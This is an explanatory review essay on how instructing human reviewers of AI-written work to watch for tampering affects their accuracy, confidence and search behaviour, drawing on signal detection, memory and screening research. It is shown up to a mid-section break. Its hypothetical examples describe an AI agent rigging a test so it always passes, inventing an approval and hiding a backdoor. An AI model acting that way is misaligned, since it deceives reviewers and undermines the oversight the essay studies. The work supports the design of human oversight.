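# Does asking reviewers to watch for tampering change how well they judge the task itself?

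## The two jobs of a reviewer and how each is scored

Someone other than the maker often checks a piece of work before anyone relies on it. Editors check manuscripts, auditors check accounts and software maintainers check code. As AI systems make more of the work, people spend more of their time checking it. Reviewers normally judge whether the work is good, but sometimes an employer also asks them to look for signs that someone or something is trying to fool them.

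Reviewers asked to watch for tampering might read more closely and judge the task better, or they might spend effort on the wrong lines and start rejecting work that is fine. No published experiment appears to have asked only some reviewers of AI work to do this and then scored all of them on both detecting tampering and judging the task, so most of the evidence comes from neighbouring fields such as memory research, code review, phishing and misinformation.

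Suppose a software project has a maintainer, a person with the authority to accept changes to it. A colleague gives a bug report to an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out multi-step jobs by itself, and the agent returns a pull request, which is a set of proposed edits with a description of what they do. The maintainer has to decide whether the edits are fit to merge into the project. The head of security has also asked the maintainer to look for anything that someone might have hidden in the change or included to mislead.

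The *main task* is the judgement the maintainer already had to make, which is whether the change is fit to merge. *Tampering* is a deliberate attempt to make work look better than it is, hide something in it or steer the reviewer. For example, the agent might have rewritten a test so that it passes whatever the code does, or claimed in the description that a senior colleague had already approved the change. An accidental bug is not tampering, however much damage it does. A *watch instruction* is any request or warning that tells a reviewer to look for tampering while doing the main task, such as the message from the head of security.

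Accounts of human oversight of AI tend to assign both jobs to the same person. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists both detecting inaccurate outputs and spotting malicious manipulation among the overseer's duties. Everyday review records do not help much in telling the two apart. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) examined 1,786 pull requests that maintainers had marked as low-value AI output, and found that in most cases the maintainers gave no reason. When they did, the reasons ranged from failed builds to "looks AI to me". Since a rejection alone is not enough to tell whether the reviewer found a fault or merely felt uneasy, an experiment has to ask about each separately.

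The main task is hard to score even when reviewers aren't told to watch for tampering. For *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the AI evaluation organisation METR had four maintainers from three open-source projects review 296 AI-written pull requests and 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. METR didn't tell them whether a human or an AI had written each one. The maintainers accepted each change or requested revisions, gave a reason for any rejection and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. They accepted only 68% of the human-written patches. If every merged patch counts as sound, these experts wrongly rejected about a third of the sound work, even though nobody had suggested manipulation as a reason to reject it. Some of this is a matter of taste, since they rated the human-written patches as about 90% of the way to acceptable on average.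 An experimenter who wants firm scores needs faults that nobody would dispute, such as planted bugs that produce a wrong output.

### Four kinds of item

Work can be good or bad on the main task, and it can be clean (free of tampering) or tampered with. In the maintainer's case the combinations look like this:

| | Clean | Tampered |
|---|---|---|
| **Good work** | A correct fix, honestly described | A correct fix whose description contains an invented approval from a senior colleague |
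| **Bad work** | A fix that misses a common case through an honest mistake | A fix that misses a common case, with a test altered so that it passes anyway |

If the main question is whether the fix works, the right answer depends only on the row, while whether to report tampering depends only on the column. A maintainer who notices the invented approval has done the tampering job well but still does not know whether the fix works. A maintainer who notices the altered test can also be fairly sure that the fix does not work, because there is seldom an innocent reason to rig a test for code that works.

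How much detecting the tampering reveals about the correct verdict depends on how the experimenter words the main question. Suppose the change fixes the bug but also adds a backdoor. If reviewers are asked "does this fix the bug?", the correct answer is yes, even though there is a backdoor. But the change isn't fit to merge, so a reviewer who is asked about that only needs to find the backdoor to answer correctly. Either wording can work, but the experimenter has to choose one before counting reviewers' errors.

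This is why the effect of a watch instruction on clean items should be measured separately. In an invented example, reviewers see 100 code changes: 40 sound and clean, 40 faulty and clean, and 20 faulty with tampering that disguises the fault. Without a watch instruction, they reject 28 of the clean faulty changes and 6 of the disguised ones. With the instruction, they reject 24 of the clean faulty changes and 18 of the disguised ones. Rejections of faulty work rise from 34 in 60 to 42 in 60, so the instruction appears to help overall, but the share of faults reviewers catch in clean work falls from 70% to 60%. If only one change in a thousand involves tampering in the real job, almost all of the instruction's effect there will be this fall.

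Leaving out clean items altogether is a worse mistake, and researchers have made it. *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment* (Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke, 2024) discusses an experiment in which people who had watched a short video about a manipulative technique were better at naming the technique used in a statement than people who hadn't. But every statement contained manipulation, so the result is equally consistent with the video making people better at detecting manipulation and with it making them see manipulation everywhere.

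### Sensitivity and threshold

Scoring the main task starts with two proportions. The *hit rate*, H, is the share of faulty work that the reviewer rejects. The *false alarm rate*, F, is the share of sound work that the reviewer rejects. Either can be misleading alone. For example, a reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect hit rate.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study how people pick out faint sounds and sights, turns these two proportions into a measure of skill and a measure of leaning. The theory assumes that each item leaves the reviewer with an impression of how faulty it seems. Impressions of sound work vary from item to item and form a bell curve; impressions of faulty work form another, further along the scale, and the two overlap. The reviewer rejects whatever lies beyond some point on the scale. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of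 signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into the point on a standard bell curve with that proportion of the area to its left. The point is measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1.

*Sensitivity*, d′ (pronounced "d prime"), is then the distance between the peaks of the two bell curves in standard deviations. At 0 the reviewer cannot tell faulty work from sound, and higher values mean better discrimination. The *threshold*, c, locates the point of rejection relative to the place where the curves cross. With rejection counted as the "yes" answer, a positive c means a leaning towards approval and a negative c a leaning towards rejection. (Some authors drop the minus sign from the formula, which reverses the reading.)

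Now suppose a watch instruction changes a reviewer's decisions on clean work as follows.

| | Before the instruction | After the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty work rejected (H) | 70% | 80% |
| Sound work rejected (F) | 20% | 30% |
| z(H) | 0.524 | 0.842 |
| z(F) | −0.842 | −0.524 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| Threshold, c | 0.16 | −0.16 |
| Accuracy if 10% of work is faulty | 79% | 71% |
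| Accuracy if 50% of work is faulty | 75% | 75% |

After the instruction, the reviewer rejects work more readily but tells faulty work from sound work exactly as well as before. Someone who looked only at the faulty work would see more rejections and wrongly conclude that the reviewer had become better at finding faults.

Whether that does any harm depends on the *base rate*, the share of items that are faulty. If 100 out of 1,000 changes are faulty, the reviewer now catches 80 faults instead of 70, but wrongly rejects 270 sound changes instead of 180. Accuracy falls from 79% to 71% because the ninety extra mistaken rejections outnumber the ten extra faults caught. With equal numbers of faulty and sound changes, accuracy would stay the same, and if most changes were faulty, it would rise. Accuracy also treats both kinds of error as equally serious, which they rarely are. A hospital might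 gladly accept ninety more needless rejections to stop ten more dangerous faults, but it should know that the reviewer has not become better at telling faulty changes from sound ones.

A change of instructions can move the threshold alone. Stanislaw and Todorov cite work in which different explanations of "reasonable doubt" altered jurors' willingness to convict but not their ability to tell the guilty from the innocent. Higham and colleagues describe a similar shift in marking essays. Higham moved from Canada, where essays averaged about 70%, to Britain, where a typical average is nearer 62%, and had to mark a first batch again. The marks came down although Higham's opinion of each essay had not changed. Reviewers of AI-written code may be doing something similar. In the survey of 239 practitioners reported in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), they describe themselves as more likely to withhold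 approval from an AI-authored change if they are still uncertain about it. That would fit a lower threshold for rejection, but self-reports don't provide a hit rate, so the survey cannot rule out a difference in sensitivity.

The tampering job has its own hits and false alarms. A hit is a reported item that was tampered with, and a false alarm is a reported item that was clean. The formulas are the same. Phishing research already scores people this way. In the test used for *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age*, participants rated 40 emails from "definitely safe" to "definitely suspicious", and the researchers calculated d′ by counting either of the two suspicious ratings as a "yes". Those participants had only one job, but a reviewer who is also told to watch for tampering needs two pairs of scores, which are best kept separate rather than merged into a single figure for "review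 quality".

d′ and c separate exactly only if both curves are bell-shaped and equally wide. Accept-or-reject answers cannot test this, but graded ratings can. Graded ratings also allow a different measure of sensitivity, the area under the curve that plots hits against false alarms at every threshold. This area equals the chance that a randomly chosen faulty item looks worse to the reviewer than a randomly chosen sound one. Comparing average ratings is no substitute, because averages also depend on how people use the scale. Higham and colleagues modelled people with identical discernment who used a seven-point scale in different ways. The gap between their average ratings for true and false news ranged from 1.00 to 2.18, while the area under the curve hardly changed.

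Having few tampered items also causes a practical problem. A reviewer who reports all five tampered items in a study has a hit rate of 100%, for which z is infinite. Stanislaw and Todorov describe a common correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of hits and the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of items of each kind. Five out of five then becomes 5.5 out of 6, or 92%. This makes z finite, but with so few tampered items, one lucky guess will still change the hit rate considerably.

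### Calibration

A reviewer's confidence matters because other people act on it. They send the doubtful verdicts to a second reviewer and let the confident ones through. *Calibration* is the match between how confident reviewers are and how often they are right. Of all the verdicts that a well-calibrated reviewer gives with 80% confidence, about 80% turn out to be correct. The following made-up reviewer gave 300 verdicts:

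| Stated confidence | Number of verdicts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 58% |
| 80% | 100 | 72% |
| 95% | 100 | 78% |

The reviewer's stated confidence is about right for its low-confidence verdicts, but when it states 95% confidence, it is wrong more than four times as often as that figure implies.

The Brier score reduces such a record to one number. For each verdict, write the stated confidence as a probability p, and let o be 1 if the verdict was correct and 0 if it was not. The score is the average squared difference:

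Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − o)²

A perfect Brier score is 0, and anyone can get 0.25 by saying 50% every time. A mistake at 95% confidence adds 0.90 to the sum, while a mistake at 60% adds 0.36. The reviewer in the table scores about 0.218. If the same person had said "69%" about every item, which is their overall share of correct verdicts, their score would have been slightly better, at 0.213, and their calibration would have been perfect. But those ratings would not have helped anyone choose which verdicts to check again, so the Brier score should accompany the table, not replace it. The score also depends on accuracy, so a watch instruction that leads to more errors will usually worsen it, even if reviewers know they are making more errors.

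The threshold example shows how calibration can worsen even when reviewers' confidence stays the same. With 10% of the work faulty, accuracy fell from 79% to 71%. If the reviewer was 79% confident on average before the drop and still is, they are now overconfident by eight percentage points.

Confidence in AI-written code appears to be a poor guide to its correctness in some conditions. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people work on programming tasks with a coding agent that produced correct code, code with a silent defect or code that visibly failed. Participants were often highly confident while missing the silent defects. That is worrying, but a measure of calibration would also have to include the times they were just as confident and the code was fine. The METR maintainers' ratings from 1 to 10 are not probabilities, so we can check whether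 their 9s were right more often than their 6s, but not whether they were right as often as they claimed.

### Suspicion as a measurable state

An organisation's instruction to watch for tampering may have no effect on how suspicious a reviewer is. The most useful account of suspicion comes from research on people working with computers. In *The Construct of State-Level Suspicion*, Bobko, Barelka and Hirshfield (2014) drew together studies from psychology, communication, management and several other fields. They defined suspicion as three things occurring at once: uncertainty, extra mental work such as thinking up other explanations for something odd, and a perception that somebody may mean harm.

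A maintainer who is simply unsure whether a fix works is not suspicious under this definition. Nor is one who has already concluded that the agent cheats, because that maintainer is no longer uncertain, only distrustful. Bobko and colleagues think that distrust can trigger suspicion and that trust inhibits it. The extra mental work is the part of the definition most directly relevant to the main task. Thinking up other explanations could lead the reviewer to a fault they would have missed, or it could use up the time they needed to find one.

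*Suspicion, Trust, and Automation* (Calhoun, Bobko and colleagues, 2017) includes a questionnaire from the same line of research. People rate twenty statements from "disagree strongly" to "agree strongly". The statements cover mental activity ("I kept thinking that some behaviors were unusual"), harmful intent ("I felt like I was being taken advantage of"), uncertainty, and suspicion in general.

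In one of Calhoun and colleagues' experiments, 261 students chose routes for a simulated military convoy with the help of an automated adviser, after a warning that enemy agents might have hacked it. Some also had to do fuel calculations by hand, decide within 15 seconds, or both. Suspicion generally fell as the mental load rose. The effect was small, explaining about 3% of the variation in scores, and it appeared in the answers about mental activity and general suspicion but not clearly in those about harmful intent or uncertainty. Scores on the different parts of the questionnaire were too closely correlated to conclude with any confidence that busy people still sense a threat and merely stop thinking about it.

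All 261 students received the warning, so the experiment cannot isolate its effect. The students were also taking advice from a machine while they worked, which differs from judging finished work. Still, if load reduces suspicion in reviewers too, the same instruction to watch for tampering could affect a maintainer with one change to read quite differently from a maintainer with forty. It would help to measure reviewers' suspicion after giving the instruction instead of assuming they are suspicious.

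### How the instruction could act

The simplest possibility is that watching for tampering takes attention from the main task, making reviewers slower or less accurate. Reviewers might put in the same effort but look in different places, finding more faults that resemble tampering and fewer of other kinds. They might reject work on weaker evidence, as in the worked example. Spotting a trick might be enough to decide the verdict on a tampered item, or the reviewer might spot it and still not know whether the work is good. Suspicion might make reviewers test their first impression against other explanations, or it might only slow them down. They could become more or less confident than their accuracy warrants. Any effect of the instruction on the first few reviews may also have worn off by the hundredth clean item in a row.

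## The attention that keeping watch takes from the main task

Psychologists use the term *prospective memory* for remembering to do something at the right moment, such as posting a letter when you pass a postbox. The usual laboratory test of it is the closest thing in memory research to an instruction to watch for tampering. People do a routine task on a computer and must also press a special key if a certain rare target appears. Looking for the target doesn't help them with the routine task.

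Valdez and Bugg (2026), in *Is Prospective Memory Monitoring Governed by Dual Processes*, ran one such test with 136 students. In each trial, a string of letters appears on the screen, and the student decides as quickly and accurately as possible whether it is a real word, pressing J for yes and F for no. A "1" at the top of the screen means there is nothing else to do, while a "2" means the student must also press Enter if the word is a fruit. If the word is "table", the right answer is J after either number, and the only difference is that after a "2" the student is also watching for fruit.

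Researchers set aside the trials in which a fruit appeared, then compare speed and accuracy on the rest, with and without the watch. The difference, called the *monitoring cost*, corresponds to the effect of a watch instruction on clean items. Some experimenters compare separate groups. In an earlier experiment with the same word task, Smith gave a target to only half the participants, and that half answered more slowly. Valdez and Bugg tested every student with and without the watch, and varied the order so that practice and tiredness would not favour either condition. Students took 625 milliseconds on average without the watch and 678 with it, and their accuracy fell from 94% to 93%.

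### Targets that the main task brings into view

How much attention keeping watch takes from the main task depends on what people are watching for. A target is *focal* if the main task already makes people process the features that identify it, and *nonfocal* if noticing it takes a separate check. For example, if the main task is to decide whether strings of letters are words, people already have to read each string, so watching for the word "crossbar" adds little work. Watching for any word that begins with c means also checking the first letter, which the main task doesn't require.

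Scullin, McDaniel and colleagues (2018), in *Thought probes during prospective memory encoding*, describe an earlier experiment of theirs with these same two targets. Participants judged 500 strings of letters before "crossbar" appeared. By then the slowing had disappeared, which suggests that people were no longer actively watching. About three-quarters of those with the focal target still remembered to press the key, but fewer than a quarter of those with the nonfocal one did. In *Looking for cues over time* (2025), the type of target also affected speed. Adding a second target slowed people down only if that target was nonfocal.

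Checking for tampering can be part of judging the task or a separate step. Suppose an AI system answers a legal question and supports its answer with a court ruling it invented. A reviewer judging whether the answer is correct has to consider the ruling anyway. Now suppose a pull request fixes a bug but also changes a file's permissions so that any user of the machine can edit it. The maintainer can work out whether the fix works without looking at the permissions, so checking them is a separate step. An instruction to watch for permission changes should therefore take more attention from the main task than an instruction to watch for false claims.

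The comparison is only rough, because people who read the word "crossbar" know at once that it is the target, whereas a reviewer can read an invented ruling carefully and still believe it. The wording of the main question also matters. A maintainer who already considers sensible permissions part of being "fit to merge" will check them with or without a warning.

How people think of the target also seems to matter. Scullin and colleagues told 89 students to watch for fruit, then immediately asked what they had in mind. Those who had concentrated on particular fruits, such as apples and bananas, later caught 69% of the targets, while those who had thought only of the general category caught 41%. The first group also tended to slow down less. This might be a reason to name specific tricks, such as altered tests and invented approvals, instead of asking reviewers to watch for "tampering". But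 the students chose how to think about the task, so those who thought of examples may have differed in other ways. The experimenters also picked the most typical fruits as targets, while a person or an AI agent trying to get something past a reviewer has reason to avoid typical tricks.

### How much the watch costs

Valdez and Bugg's other experiment gave the students more to do. They memorised five words at a time while pressing keys to follow an asterisk around the screen, and in some trials they also watched for fruit among the words. Watching slowed the key presses from 694 to 744 milliseconds. Accuracy on the keys stayed at 94%, and students recalled about 4.2 of the five words whether or not they were watching for fruit. That fits the usual pattern, in which watching slows people down but reduces their accuracy little or not at all. But this is weak evidence that watching doesn't harm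 accuracy, because people who get nearly everything right have little room to show a loss or a gain. Code review is harder, as the METR maintainers showed when they rejected patches that had already been merged.

Both experiments also included a stretch in which watched and unwatched trials alternated. Students then slowed down even on the trials in which they had nothing to watch for. In the word task, these trials took 692 milliseconds, compared with 625 when no watched trials came in between. Valdez and Bugg were replicating a 2003 experiment by Guynn, who explained such results by dividing watching into a general readiness, which people find hard to switch on and off, and the actual checking, which they can start and stop from one item to the next. The asterisk task fitted that account, since unwatched trials in the mixture were slower than normal but faster than watched ones. The word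 task fitted it less well, because its unwatched trials were hardly any faster than its watched ones. A project that asks maintainers to watch for tampering only in changes from AI agents may therefore also slow down their reviews of changes from people, if both arrive in the same queue.

Peper and Ball (2023), in *Strategic monitoring improves prospective memory*, combined 25 experiments, all with nonfocal targets. Their meta-analysis compared participants who knew where targets could appear, for example only in the second block or only among real words, with participants who believed that a target could come at any time. It did not compare watching with not watching. Where no target could come, the informed participants were faster by 0.45 standard deviations, a moderate difference, and more accurate by 0.09, a very small one. So people save effort if they know when they can stop watching,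 though Valdez and Bugg's results suggest that they don't save all of it.

Knowing where to look also helped people catch targets, but not in every arrangement. The gain was 0.46 standard deviations when the watched items came in blocks and 0.49 when people could see a watched stretch approaching. When watched and unwatched items came in random order, the gain was only 0.10, which could easily be chance. This suggests giving a maintainer the riskier changes in a batch rather than scattering them through the day.

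Response times can miss some of the attention that keeping watch takes. Koslov, Bulls and Lewis-Peacock (2022), in *Distinct monitoring strategies underlie costs and performance in prospective memory*, tracked the eyes of 30 students who were searching for a horizontal arrow among tilted ones. A photograph of a face and one of a scene appeared above and below the arrows. In some trials students could ignore the photographs, and in others they had to watch for a particular one. They had 1.9 seconds to respond to each display. Watching slowed their answers about the arrows by 111 milliseconds when the search was easy, 75 when it was moderately hard and 37 when it was hard. Accuracy fell by about 1.5 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

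The eye movements suggest that keeping watch took more attention from the main task when that task was harder, although those times alone would suggest the opposite. In the easy search, students looked at the arrows for about as long with the watch as without it. In the hard search, they looked at them for 979 milliseconds with the watch and 1,030 without it. Perhaps they had too little time left to slow down much further, so the glances at the photographs took time from the arrows. A reviewer with a fixed twenty minutes per change could be in the same position. The review would take twenty minutes with or without the instruction to keep watch, so its length would not reveal any attention lost from the main task.

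Koslov and colleagues also found that on the roughly 41% of displays where students did not slow down, they spent 174 milliseconds less on the arrows than when they weren't keeping watch. That figure probably exaggerates the effect, because picking out the fastest responses also picks out the displays that students spent less time looking at.

### Telling the cost of watching from the cost of carrying on

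People can do worse on the main task after a watch instruction for reasons unrelated to watching. In the last of Scullin and colleagues' experiments, students judged 100 strings of letters, were told to watch for fruits, and then judged 510 more strings, with the first fruit on trial 501. A comparison group judged the same number of strings with nothing to watch for, and only had to remember the word "fruits" and the key Q for a memory test at the end.

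| Group | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Time before (ms) | Time after (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching for fruit (30 people) | 86% | 82% | 991 | 1,029 |
| Watching for fruit, after questions about their thoughts (89 people) | 87% | 83% | 913 | 961 |
| Not watching (30 people) | 86% | 82% | 881 | 935 |

The people who were watching lost four percentage points of accuracy and slowed down by 38 milliseconds. Those who weren't watching lost the same four points and slowed down slightly more, so boredom or tiredness, rather than watching, may have caused the decline. The experiment doesn't prove that watching has no effect, however. The comparison group was also keeping something in mind, and with only 30 people in a group whose scores varied by about nine points, a real loss of a point or two could easily go unnoticed.

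An experiment much closer to real checking work has the same problem. Moore, Nesmith and colleagues (2024), in *Search efforts and face recognition*, asked 351 people to imagine that they were working at the door of a nightclub. They saw one face at a time and decided whether the person was over 25. In a second round they also watched for four people whom the club had banned. Accuracy on age fell from 75% to 72%, and the average decision time rose from 1,203 to 1,394 milliseconds. The round with the watch always came second and there was no comparison group, so accuracy might have fallen even without the watch. The slowing is harder to dismiss, because practice should have been making people faster in the second round, which had only 50 faces. The increase of 191 milliseconds is also more than three times the slowing in Scullin and colleagues' comparison group. But that group judged words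 rather than ages, so this is suggestive at best.

An organisation that wants to know how its own instruction to watch for tampering affects reviews therefore needs some reviewers who never receive it. Comparing this month's reviews with last month's would repeat the mistake.

### A cost with nothing to find

Keeping watch takes attention from the main task even when the thing being watched for never appears. *How important is importance for prospective memory?* (Walter and Meier, 2014) reviews an experiment in which Loft and colleagues asked people to watch for eight target words while doing a word task. For some participants, none of the targets appeared. Loft and colleagues also told some people that the watch mattered more than the main task, and told others the reverse. Those who thought the watch mattered more were slower on the main task, even when no targets appeared. The extra time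 can't have come from reacting to targets, so it must have come from looking for them or getting ready to.

Stressing importance does not always have this effect. In another experiment that Walter and Meier describe, Einstein and colleagues had people sort words into categories while watching for either one particular word or any word containing the syllable "tor". Telling people that the watch was important made them do worse at the sorting and catch more targets, but only when they were watching for the syllable. People watching for the whole word already caught nearly every target, so they had little room to improve. In a few of the other experiments in the review, stressing importance did not make performance on the main task any worse, but in most it did.

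The instruction's tone may therefore matter as well as its content. Asking reviewers to "please keep an eye out for anything odd" could affect their verdicts differently from telling them "this is now your most important duty," even if both instructions list the same tricks.

Even a small drop in accuracy on the main task matters when tampering is rare. Suppose a project reviews 1,000 changes a year, one of which involves tampering, and keeping watch lowers accuracy on the main task by one percentage point, as it did in Valdez and Bugg's word task. The project would get about ten more wrong verdicts a year, but would have a better chance of catching the one tampered change. That could still be worthwhile if the tampering is dangerous enough. The one-point drop is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the figure for code review.

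### Why people slow down

Psychologists disagree about what causes the slowing, and the answer affects what a manager should do about it. One view is that the main task and the watch share a limited capacity, so whatever one uses is unavailable to the other. Smith holds that noticing a target always takes some of this capacity. Einstein and McDaniel's *multiprocess* view is that people must monitor for some targets, mostly nonfocal ones, while others can bring the intention to mind without monitoring. Heathcote, Loft and Remington propose a rival explanation, *delay theory*, in which people process the main task as well as ever but deliberately delay their answer so that they have time to notice a target.

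A simple model of decisions makes the difference clearer. A person gathers evidence about an item at some rate, v, and answers on reaching a stopping point, b. Adding the time t₀ that it takes to see the item and press a key gives the response time:

T = t₀ + b / v

Suppose that t₀ is 0.2 seconds, the stopping point is 100 units of evidence and the person gathers 200 units a second. The answer comes after 0.7 seconds. If watching uses up capacity, the rate might drop to 180, and the answer then comes after about 0.76 seconds. If watching makes people hold back, the stopping point might rise to 111, and the answer again comes after about 0.76 seconds. Average response times cannot tell the two apart. (The stopping point is not the threshold c from the scoring of reviewers. It concerns how long a person deliberates before giving any verdict, while c concerns which verdict they lean towards.)

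The two explanations predict different results under a deadline. Suppose the person has to answer after 0.7 seconds. If they were only holding back their answer, they have gathered the usual 100 units by then, and their answer should be as good as it would have been if they weren't watching for a target. Their watching will suffer instead, because they have to answer before they have finished looking for a target. If watching has reduced their capacity, they have gathered only 90 units, and their answer will be worse.

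The same reasoning applies to a maintainer with twenty minutes per change. According to delay theory, the maintainer should judge the fix about as well as before, but may miss the tampering. With no time limit, the maintainer would take longer and judge the fix at least as well as before. If the problem is limited capacity, the maintainer will understand the fix less well after twenty minutes. Extra time would make up for some of that, but no longer asking the maintainer to watch for tampering, or giving that job to somebody else, should work better.

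For simple tasks such as judging words, the evidence has mostly supported the idea that people hold back. When researchers fit models of this kind to people's answers and response times, they usually find that the stopping point has moved but the rate has not. However, Koslov and colleagues cite contrary evidence from an experiment in which Anderson and McDaniel encouraged some people to answer the main task more slowly and others to answer it faster. The faster group caught more targets, whereas the slower group should have caught more if delay is what gives people time to notice them.

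Limits on capacity seem to show more when the work is harder. Boag, Strickland and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the effects of prospective memory and ongoing task difficulty*, gave 48 people a simplified version of air traffic control. In each of 1,600 trials, they had up to eight seconds to judge whether two aircraft would pass too close to each other. They also had to watch for certain speeds and press a different key if they saw them. The easy rule was to look for a speed ending in 0 or 5, and the hard rule was to subtract one speed from the other and check whether the result ended in 7. With the hard rule, accuracy on the main task fell from 80.1% to 78.6%, and the average response time rose from 2.71 to 3.35 seconds.

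Boag and colleagues' model explained these results only if people had both moved capacity from the main task to the watch and raised the stopping point for their main answers. Most of the lost accuracy came from pairs of aircraft that were on course to pass too close, in the blocks where this was easy to see. People caught 88.8% of these with the easy rule and 85.9% with the hard one. Accuracy on safe pairs did not reliably change, so the hit rate fell without a clear rise in false alarms.

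This experiment is probably the best guide to how a demanding watch affects demanding work, though it has limits. Everyone always had something to watch for, so it compares a hard watch with an easy one and doesn't measure how much worse people do when they watch than when they don't. One trial in five contained a target, far more than a maintainer would meet. People ran out of time in fewer than one trial in a hundred, so the deadline was seldom tight enough to show what happens when a reviewer has to hurry.

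Code review also differs from these experiments in how people respond. Boag and colleagues' participants pressed the special key instead of giving their verdict on the aircraft, and Koslov and colleagues likewise allowed only one response per display. Participants who answered the main task too early lost the chance to report the target, so they had good reason to hold back. *Automaticity and Control in Prospective Memory* (Gilbert, Hadjipavlou and Raoelison, 2013) offers a third explanation that also depends on rival responses. In its computer model, being ready to report a target partly activates that response even when there is no target, so the main answer takes longer to win the competition. A maintainer can usually give a verdict on the fix and raise a concern about tampering in the same review, so these two sources of delay may matter less in code review than in the laboratory, although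 a loss of capacity would not go away so easily.

### Warnings that interrupt the work

The main task can also make people worse at keeping watch, particularly if the warning arrives while they are busy. In *More Harm Than Good?*, Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues (2016) measured how being in the middle of another task affects people's response to security messages that pop up on a computer. Earlier research had measured the effect of such interruptions on the task.

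In the first experiment, people in a brain scanner responded to permission warnings, either on their own or during a memory task. When a warning interrupted the task, the medial temporal lobe, which people need to recall facts such as what they have learned about security, was much less active. The larger the drop in activity, the more likely people were to go against the warning's advice. When the warning came right after the task, activity was about the same as when people responded to the warning alone. A second experiment, conducted online with a web browser warning, showed that better timing also made people less likely to disregard the message. According to *Why We Disregard Security Warnings*, an account of the research by BYU Marriott, the business school where most of the team worked, 87% of people disregarded messages that appeared while they were transferring a confirmation code.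 They paid more attention after watching a video or while waiting for a page to load.

These messages called for immediate action, while a watch instruction has to be kept in mind, so the figures may not apply to it. Still, a reminder about tampering that appears while a maintainer is tracing a bug could leave the verdict on the fix unchanged because the maintainer didn't notice it. The reminder would probably work better before the maintainer opens the change, or between changes.

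## How looking for one kind of fault changes which others are found

An instruction to watch for tampering could change what reviewers find without changing how attentive they are, because it can affect where they look and when they stop. A maintainer looking for tampering might read the network calls and file permissions line by line, then skim the date calculation that contains an ordinary bug. Psychologists have measured this kind of effect mainly in people searching images, such as luggage X-rays, and software researchers have run a few experiments on it in code review.

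### How a target steers the search

Nobody can examine every part of a cluttered picture at once, so people search with a mental description of what they want to find, which psychologists call a *target template*. Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues (2019), in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, explain how this works with airport X-rays, which colour objects by material. Metal weapons usually appear blue, most explosives orange and many materials in between green. A screener looking for a gun can therefore go from one blue region to the next and mostly ignore the rest. The search ends when the screener finds a gun or decides to give up, and that decision depends partly on how long they have looked and on their mistakes with earlier bags.

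A screener who also has to look for bombs must search for orange objects as well as blue ones. Eye-tracking experiments show that adding a second colour makes the whole search less selective. People searching for two colours look more often at objects of neither colour, which cannot be targets, than they do when searching for one.

The resulting loss of speed or accuracy is the *dual-target cost*. Godwin, Menneer and colleagues (2010) measured it with 18 students in *The impact of relative prevalence on dual-target search for threat items*. Each picture showed twelve separate objects. Half the pictures included one threat and the rest had none. In one block of 160 pictures the students looked only for guns and knives, in another only for home-made bombs, and in another for both. They pressed a button for "present" or "absent" and heard a tone if they were wrong.

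The students' sensitivity, d′, was 2.4 when they looked for guns and knives, 2.2 when they looked for bombs and 1.8 when they looked for both. For someone with no leaning towards either button, those values would mean about 88%, 86% and 82% correct answers. The threshold for pressing "present" did not reliably change, so the students had become worse at telling dangerous bags from safe ones. They also took longer when looking for both. They did a practice session and then three sessions that counted, and the loss of sensitivity was still there in the last one. It didn't seem to matter whether the two kinds of threat were equally common or one was nine times as common as the other, but with only six people in each arrangement, the experiment could have missed a difference.

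*Spotting IEDs Amid the iPods* (2007), an article in ASIS International's magazine for security professionals, reported similar figures from tests by two of the same researchers, Cave and Menneer. People found 88.9% of guns and knives when they looked only for those, 87% of explosives when they looked only for those, and 83.4% of threats when they looked for both kinds. Only a fifth of the pictures contained a threat. Cave advised having different people look for different items whenever feasible.

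These combined scores don't show which search got worse. People could have found guns as well as before while missing many more bombs, or the reverse. For an organisation that tells its reviewers to watch for tampering, this is the most important detail, because reviewers who miss some tampering still do the main task as well as before unless they also miss more ordinary bugs.

The effect of adding a second target also depends on how different it is from the first. In X-ray images, people can look for guns and knives together almost as if they were one kind of thing, because both appear in blue. In the experiments that Donnelly and colleagues review, accuracy fell when the two targets differed in colour. Similarity might matter in code review too. Looking for a function that works only on the test inputs is more like looking for bugs than looking for an invented approval is, so it might interfere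 less with finding them. This is close to the distinction between focal and nonfocal targets, but here the second target affects what people inspect as well as how long they take.

Maintainers reading code follow its logic from line to line, which is quite unlike scanning a picture for blue patches. The luggage experiments give good reason to expect that reviewers will do somewhat worse when they look for two kinds of fault at once, if the two searches have little in common, but they don't show how large the effect would be in code review.

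### When a first find ends the search

In the 1960s, radiologists noticed that they were more likely to miss an abnormality in an image if they had already found another one. They called this *satisfaction of search*, on the theory that they felt satisfied after the first find and stopped looking.

Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, adapted the problem for people without medical training. Sixty volunteers looked for "ghosts in the forest", half-transparent faces hidden in photographs of woodland. Each photograph contained no face, one or two, and the volunteers had an average of 30 seconds for each photograph. The researchers made three versions of every test scene, one with an easy face, one with a faint face and one with both, so the faint face was exactly as hard to see whether or not the easy one was there.

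Volunteers found 58.3% of the faint faces that appeared alone, but only 48.1% of those that shared a scene with an easy-to-see face. They also gave up sooner after finding the easy face, searching for 12.8 seconds when they missed the faint one, compared with about 16.5 seconds when they missed a faint face that appeared alone. People who usually searched longer after finding the first face tended to miss fewer second faces. Eighteen radiologists did a shorter version of the task and found 68.5% of the faint faces that appeared alone, but 50% of those that appeared with an easy one.

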